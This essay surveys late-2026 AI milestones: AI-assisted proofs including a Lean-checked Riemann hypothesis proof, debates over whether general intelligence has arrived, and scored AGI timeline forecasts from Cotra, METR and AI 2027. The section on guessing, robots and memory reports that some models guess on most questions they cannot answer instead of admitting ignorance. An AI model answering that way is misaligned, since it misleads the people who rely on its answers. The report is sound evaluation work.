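Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of each of $m$ possible links. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. One way to find it is to add links from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would close a loop. But sorting the links takes roughly $m \log m$ steps, and computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to $m$. No method can do better than that, because it has to look at every price.

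Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe how close they had come. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan reached the goal with an algorithm that makes random choices. The fastest known algorithm without randomness, which Chazelle published in 2000, takes about $m\,\alpha$ steps. The factor $\alpha$ grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they did not know how fast that was.

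In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that takes linear time and uses no randomness. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) and that their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify the work. Aaronson (2026) discussed the algorithm in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, along with other results from that week. Outsiders know little about Astra's training except that its pretraining loss was unusually low.

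The new algorithm will save almost no time, because $\alpha$ was already so small. If it works by comparing prices, as the open problem required, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm must always have run in linear time too. So Astra added knowledge about how hard the problem is, which is what theorists had wanted.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any number $x$. For the first trillion whole numbers it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 is about the zeros of a related function, the zeta function, and it limits how large the error can get. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

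$$|\pi(x)-\text{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the true count and $\text{li}(x)$ is the estimate. At a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million. Computers can check the error only for numbers within their reach, while a proof covers all of them.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026. He had found it over about six weeks with an unreleased version of Claude, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but got a partial result about the zeros. The company presented this result as an example of AI extending mathematicians' ideas.

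Alpöge did much more than set the problem. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding a substitute (a long chain of mathematical transformations) and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Freedom Bunker's account credits Claude with the chain itself. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

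A written version came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers used on the proof have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect one.

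A kernel doesn't check whether the final theorem is actually the Riemann hypothesis, so volunteers compared it with the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and found an exact match. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof within a day of the release.

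Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet say why, which limits what they can do with the proof for now. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said a correct proof that people understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" linking branches of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

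### What is left of the recombination claim

The three results rule out the idea that these systems work as lookup tables. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is the clearest evidence, because most mathematicians believed the conjecture. Repeating the usual view in the training text would have produced the answer that the conjecture was probably true.

A milder version of the claim is that models combine known ideas without adding new ones. Much of the evidence fits this. The unit distance proof applies known number theory to a geometric question. According to Not Boring, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Riemann proof seems to rely heavily on recent work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, two large bodies of existing theory.

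Experts said something similar about the proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture implies, roughly, that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the proof in November. A team at the startup Physical Superintelligence had built it on output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to 72news.ru (2026), four Stanford researchers who wrote a fuller explanation said the proof combined known ideas in a completely new and more complicated way.

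But most good human mathematics also recombines existing ideas. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s using theories that other people had built. If recombination includes finding a connection that specialists missed for 80 years, then being able only to recombine is no longer much of a limit on models.

The critics' strongest remaining argument is that models can't come up with the concepts and questions that open new fields. These results don't settle that, because people had posed all three problems decades earlier and stated precisely what would count as success. Claude's part in the chain of transformations may turn out to be a new idea of this deeper kind, but mathematicians will have to understand it before they can judge.

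The successes are also unlikely to have been flukes. In August 2026 an early version of Astra solved ten open problems with about $2,000 of computation, though OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture, an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP. The two proofs give different bounds, so one was not simply a copy of the other.

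Reasoning models learn from checked answers as well as from predicting text, so their results in mathematics don't show that predicting text would have been enough. Mathematics also has more checked answers than almost any other subject. The critics' description of a system trained on human text fits GPT-3 better than it fits the models of 2026.

### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

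Months before these proofs, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. The four researchers work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Virginia. They assume that people have general intelligence, which they define as enough breadth across subjects and depth within them, and they treat it as a matter of degree.

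They then argue that general intelligence can't require being free of errors or good at everything, because no person is. They add that it doesn't have to work like a human mind or exceed human ability.

What remains is the kind of evidence on which we judge one another. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes three tiers of it:

- Ordinary literacy and conversation, as in Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages.
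- Expert work, such as a gold medal at an olympiad, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve.

Chen and colleagues think the best models had reached the first two tiers. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans (quoted from the essay in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They argue that we would credit a person with general intelligence on less evidence, and conclude that "by reasonable standards" the models have it too (Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably reaches the third tier, at least in mathematics and with an expert's help.

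The best part of the argument is its appeal to consistency, since it is unfair to deny that a model is intelligent because it makes mistakes if people make mistakes too. The step from a sample of achievements to general ability is weaker. In people, abilities tend to go together, so we can infer a lot about the rest from a few tests. Abilities are much less closely linked in models. GPT-4, for example, reached the top 1% in a biology olympiad but did no better than guessing in a school mathematics contest. The same list of achievements is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, even if we apply the same standard to both.

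*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second phrase often means a machine that can do most human work. Someone could accept everything Chen and colleagues say about general intelligence without expecting such a machine.

### Performance and intelligence

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues briefly in *Nature* and at greater length in Marcus's newsletter. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* accuses Chen and colleagues of confusing performance on particular tasks with intelligence. It includes correct solutions to open mathematical problems among the achievements that mislead people, so more such solutions would not by themselves change the three writers' minds.

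They rely on a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which says that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter wrote it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An agent that does very well in one environment and badly in the rest gets a low overall score.

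One of the reply's two arguments is that benchmark scores don't carry over to the real world. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical models that still gave accurate answers when key information was missing, but became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This argument fits their definition, though the studies they cite are from 2023 to 2025 and Acemoglu's figure is a forecast.

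The other argument is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they hadn't seen before, but nobody would conclude that pigeons reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compared how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people often withheld judgement while the models gave confident ratings.

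This second argument conflicts with the definition. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent only on how well it does, whatever goes on inside it, so a giant lookup table that achieved its goals in every environment would get a perfect score. The examples are also evidence about performance, just over a wider range of situations. We doubt that pigeons reason because they fail at other tasks, and the news experiment found a difference in how the models behaved when they were uncertain.

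The two sides therefore disagree less about what intelligence is than they seem to. Both definitions can be tested by behaviour, and the question is how wide a range of situations today's models can handle.

### Guessing, robots and memory

The models are very uneven, according to their makers. In spring 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman estimated that the company was 70% to 80% of the way to AGI, but said its AI still struggled with some very basic tasks.

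One such task is admitting ignorance. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported results for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning tree algorithm, on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The share of its answers that were wrong also depends on how many it knew. If it knew 60 out of 100, it would guess wrongly on about 24 of the other 40 and decline 16, so 24 of its 84 answers, or 29%, would be wrong. That is still far too many for someone who needs to rely on them.

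The proofs don't answer this objection, because in mathematics a checker can discard the wrong guesses. But guessing doesn't seem to be built into language models. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The difference is so large that the rate probably depends a lot on how each company trains its models and what it rewards.

Physicists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean with which to test whether a model's calculations have brought them closer to a theory. In late November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who works at OpenAI, posted a paper on quantum gravity that he had written with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied that it did not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solved none of the serious problems. Another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, was impressed by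 the amount of calculation, which would once have taken years (Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki" odnaleziony*). Both could be right, because a model can do a huge amount of competent calculation without getting any closer to a theory.

Robots are further behind. In Meta's 2026 tests, the better of two robot models picked up an object and put it in the right place in about half its trials. Chen and colleagues can rightly answer that general intelligence doesn't require a capable body, since a paralysed person has it. But a paralysed person could still tell a helper how to clear a table and notice when a glass was about to fall. Failures caused by the robots' grippers and motors are weak evidence about intelligence. But if the robots fail because the models misjudge what will happen next, LeCun's objection holds, and proofs in number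 theory don't answer it.

The last objection, from Sutton, is that models don't keep learning on the job. The Riemann proof weakens this a little. The project took about six weeks and its results filled 17 million lines, so models can evidently use written records to keep a long project going. But mathematics is unusually well suited to working from written records. Once Lean has checked a theorem, anyone can build on it without remembering how it came about, whereas a nurse or a manager learns a great deal that never gets written down.

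Whether a general intelligence must be able to learn in this way also depends on the definition. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation. By Chen and colleagues' standard, he had general intelligence. But he could not have held a job that required him to remember last week's decisions, and an employer would have much the same problem with a model that can't learn from its first year of work.

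## Forecasts of the date from 2020 to 2026, scored

Between 2020 and 2026, nearly every well-known forecast of general AI moved to an earlier date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found the same shift in surveys of experts, on public forecasting sites and in models based on computing power. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence, but it does so only up to a point, because the forecasters had all watched the same language models improve.

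Survey forecasts depend heavily on the question asked. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the median was 2047. Researchers also estimated when machines would take over all human labour, and that median moved from 2164 to 2116. Employers need time to adopt new machines, but the 69 years between the two later medians seems too long for that. More likely, many respondents hadn't compared their two answers.

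Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines general AI by a list of tests, some involving robots. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts there had shortened from about 50 years to about five years by 2025. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out during that period, but these two figures don't show how much of the change followed either model.

The founders of Google DeepMind give some of the earliest dates. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, gives a vaguer forecast that AGI might come "perhaps within the next decade or less".

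Two other forecasts have shaped much of the debate. One is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The other is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

| Forecast | Method | Target | Date given | Later revision and reason |
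|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Computing power needed, then when it becomes affordable | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 | About 2040, in 2022; mainly a lower bar for the target |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Survey | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2060 | 2047, in 2023, after ChatGPT |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Survey | Machines doing all human labour | Median 2164 | 2116, in 2023, after ChatGPT |
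| Metaculus, around 2020 | Pooled forecasts | Passing a list of tests | About 50 years away | About five years away by 2025, after GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Scenario built on trends | Automated coding, then superintelligence | 2027 (most likely year, not median) | Mid-2028 to mid-2030; slower progress in 2025 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Personal judgement | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 | He said he was moving his date nearer |
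| Legg, November 2026 | Personal judgement | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | None yet; he called it provisional |

### Cotra's method: how much computing power, and who can pay for it

Branwen had reached his rough date of 2038 by extending a curve of prediction errors. Cotra started from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. She first estimated the computing power needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and then the year when somebody could afford it.

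The difficulty is deciding what counts as training a brain. It could mean growing up, or it could mean the whole of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out the six answers Cotra considered, which she called anchors, and how much weight she gave each:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
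| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within weeks or years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

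Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model improved it or made it worse. A word prediction can be checked almost at once, while a business strategy might take years to evaluate. In her median estimates, each step up in horizon multiplies the computing power needed by about 300.

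Cotra expected three trends to make the required computation affordable. Better methods would halve the amount required every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending would jump until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

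With a constant growth rate, the second half of the method comes down to one formula:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(\text{operations needed} / \text{operations available now})}{\ln(\text{growth per year})}$$

The medium-horizon anchor, close to the middle of her weights, is about 95 billion times the computing power used to train GPT-3. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's assumptions amounted to 3.6-fold growth in computing power a year, counting better methods as extra computing power. At that rate the gap closes in about 20 years, around 2040. (Her own median was later, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow after 2025.) Later figures from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold a year, which closes the gap in 11 years, around 2031.

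Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how fast methods would improve. She expected about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. She had based her figure mainly on a paper about image recognition and had said that she had researched this part least. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to her model with a median of 2043. When John Crox later put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median became 2030.

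The anchors attracted a lot of criticism but matter less than they seem to. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, but 10.7-fold annual growth covers that difference in only about five years.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the chance of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was a change of target rather than the language models of those two years. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost any job a person can do remotely. By 2022 she thought AI would only need to automate most AI research, because faster research would soon produce the rest. The continued success of deep learning played a smaller part because her model had already assumed it.

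Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made the main objection to the method. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he expected AI sooner. He doubted that a brain's computation reveals much about what a machine needs, and he expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. In a later essay, Alexander replies that researchers have found no such methods, and that reasoning models were too small a change to count.

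Anthropic's figures support Yudkowsky more strongly than that. Computing power itself accounts for a factor of 3.6 in Epoch AI's 10.7, which matches Cotra's total only by coincidence. If training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's, they would have reached about $7\times10^{26}$ operations by mid-2026, but most of Anthropic's models that year stayed under $10^{26}$. Better methods made up the difference, which weakens any forecast based on a threshold in operations, even without a dramatic break.

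### METR's method: how long a task a model can finish

METR avoids guessing about brains by measuring what models can already do. It gives models and skilled professionals the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time people take as the measure of difficulty. For each model it then fits a curve to the success rate. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve can be written as

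$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this isn't how long a model can work by itself. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes such a task several times faster than a person does.

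*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 197 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023.

In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. These figures fit the older ones fairly well. Task length rose 600-fold in three and a half years, from GPT-4's four minutes to Astra's 40 hours, which is one doubling every four and a half months.

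To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that would count as general AI. Suppose it is a working year, which is 50 times Astra's horizon and so 5.6 doublings away. Models would reach it in spring 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling and in autumn 2029 at the long-run rate of 197 days, so even a large disagreement about the trend changes the date by only a year and a half.

The measurements are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. METR's November update has longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

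Marcus thinks a 50% success rate is far too low a bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, pointed out that the horizon of about 16 hours applied only to software tasks and shrank when METR required 80% success. The 80% horizon was about four hours. Those two figures imply that $\beta = 1$, and the same curve then gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes. That number is an extrapolation, since METR has too few short tasks to measure it, but it shows how poorly a 50% horizon measures reliability. It is a weaker objection to the forecast, because METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80%. If horizons at higher success rates follow the same trend, models will still become reliable, but later.

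### Clean tasks and real work

The main objection to METR's measure is that its tasks are unusually tidy. Each one is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. In most jobs, people have to work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues, and produce results that nobody can score immediately.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated from company reports that OpenAI's models reached 80% success on real internal tasks of only about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

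Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Researchers may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay general AI by only about 18 months, or five doublings at the current pace. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would matter more. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern lasts, a date based on METR's trend will be too early by an increasing amount.

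Results on METR's newest tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* combined the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete with the idea that AI would speed up AI research. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far more capable than people) by the end of the year.

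The project's own check, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, assuming progress continued at its 2025 pace. Two of the scenario's writers expected it to start even later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding, the starting point, was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored a large set of AI forecasts. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) cites an estimate that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. At that speed, the events it sets at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. This would be a very good forecast by the standards of the field, but the estimate covers only the early part of the scenario. The scenario's most disputed claim, that automated research leads quickly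 to superintelligence, is about a stage that hasn't happened yet.

In November METR published a study of how much Anthropic's models were speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

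Anthropic had some of the key evidence removed from the published version, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that conclusion. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This affects the forecast because progress driven mainly by money slows when spending does, whereas a speed-up from AI could keep producing further speed-ups.

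### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

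| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
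| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests in the table, but he still predicted far too little progress. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. His revenue forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

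The biggest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked an easier question, whether AI would solve such a problem or give substantial help by 2040, and the median expert gave a 60% chance. In October 2026 Todd, who had given AI a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027, wrote that it seemed to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, resolved the panel's question in November, 14 years before the deadline. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus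 called "pure fantasy".

Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too strong, at least for shorter forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which people forecast AI test scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on several other tests, though they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity. They might have done much worse on a question about 2030, because the effect of a small error in the rate of progress grows each year.

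Todd's rule is that developments take one to three times as long as company leaders predict. If that holds for Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive in roughly two to nine years, between 2028 and 2035. The rule comes from much shorter forecasts, so it may not hold for this one.

### What a belief about the route does to the date

In a survey included in a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question did not include a date, so the answers do not show that respondents thought general AI was far away. A respondent could expect scaling to fail and still expect somebody to find the missing idea by 2030, or could expect scaling to succeed, but only in 2060.

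To get from one question to the other, a forecaster needs two more numbers. Suppose general AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 if the current route is enough and a 10% chance if it isn't. If $r$ is the probability that the route is enough,

$$P(\text{by 2030}) = 0.7\,r + 0.1\,(1-r)$$

The total is 40% at $r = 50\%$ and 52% at $r = 70\%$. Someone who agrees with the majority in the AAAI survey and puts $r$ at 20% gets 22%, which is low but not low enough to justify ignoring the possibility.

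The 10% deserves as much scrutiny as $r$. Yudkowsky expected that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for something faster and probably find it. A forecaster who agrees might replace the 10% with 40%. The total is then 55% when $r$ is 50% and 61% when $r$ is 70%, so the dispute about the route affects the total half as much as it does with 10%.

### Why a beaten forecast doesn't confirm the date

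By the same arithmetic, a surprisingly good benchmark score should usually change a forecast only slightly. To move $r$ from 50% to 70%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 2.3 times as likely to appear if the current route is enough as if something is missing. High scores on checkable tasks are seldom such strong evidence, because many people who doubt the route also expect models to master whatever they can practise. If a score has a 90% chance of appearing when the route is enough and an 80% chance when it isn't, seeing it raises $r$ only from 50% to 53%, and the chance of general AI by 2030 from 40% to 42%.

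A beaten forecast is better evidence about the speed of progress than about whether the route is enough. If the route is enough, faster progress makes an early date more likely, so the 70% in the formula should rise as well. Todd's results are a good reason for a change such as raising it to 80%, which brings the total to 45% with $r$ still at 50%.

A forecast can get the intermediate steps right and still get the date wrong. Cotra was right that deep learning would keep improving with scale, and roughly right about spending and the price of computation, but one wrong growth rate moved her answer by about 20 years. The judgment that her date was wrong is itself provisional, because it rests on comparing her median with newer forecasts. Nobody can score any of these forecasts on the date itself until general AI arrives or the predicted date passes. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved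 forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026. This may be because companies need more time to adopt the models, or because the models still lack something that most jobs require. Another record in mathematics would fit both explanations. It would be more informative if a model designed a test of AI that METR's researchers wanted to use, because people who think the current route doesn't give models judgement don't expect a model to do that.
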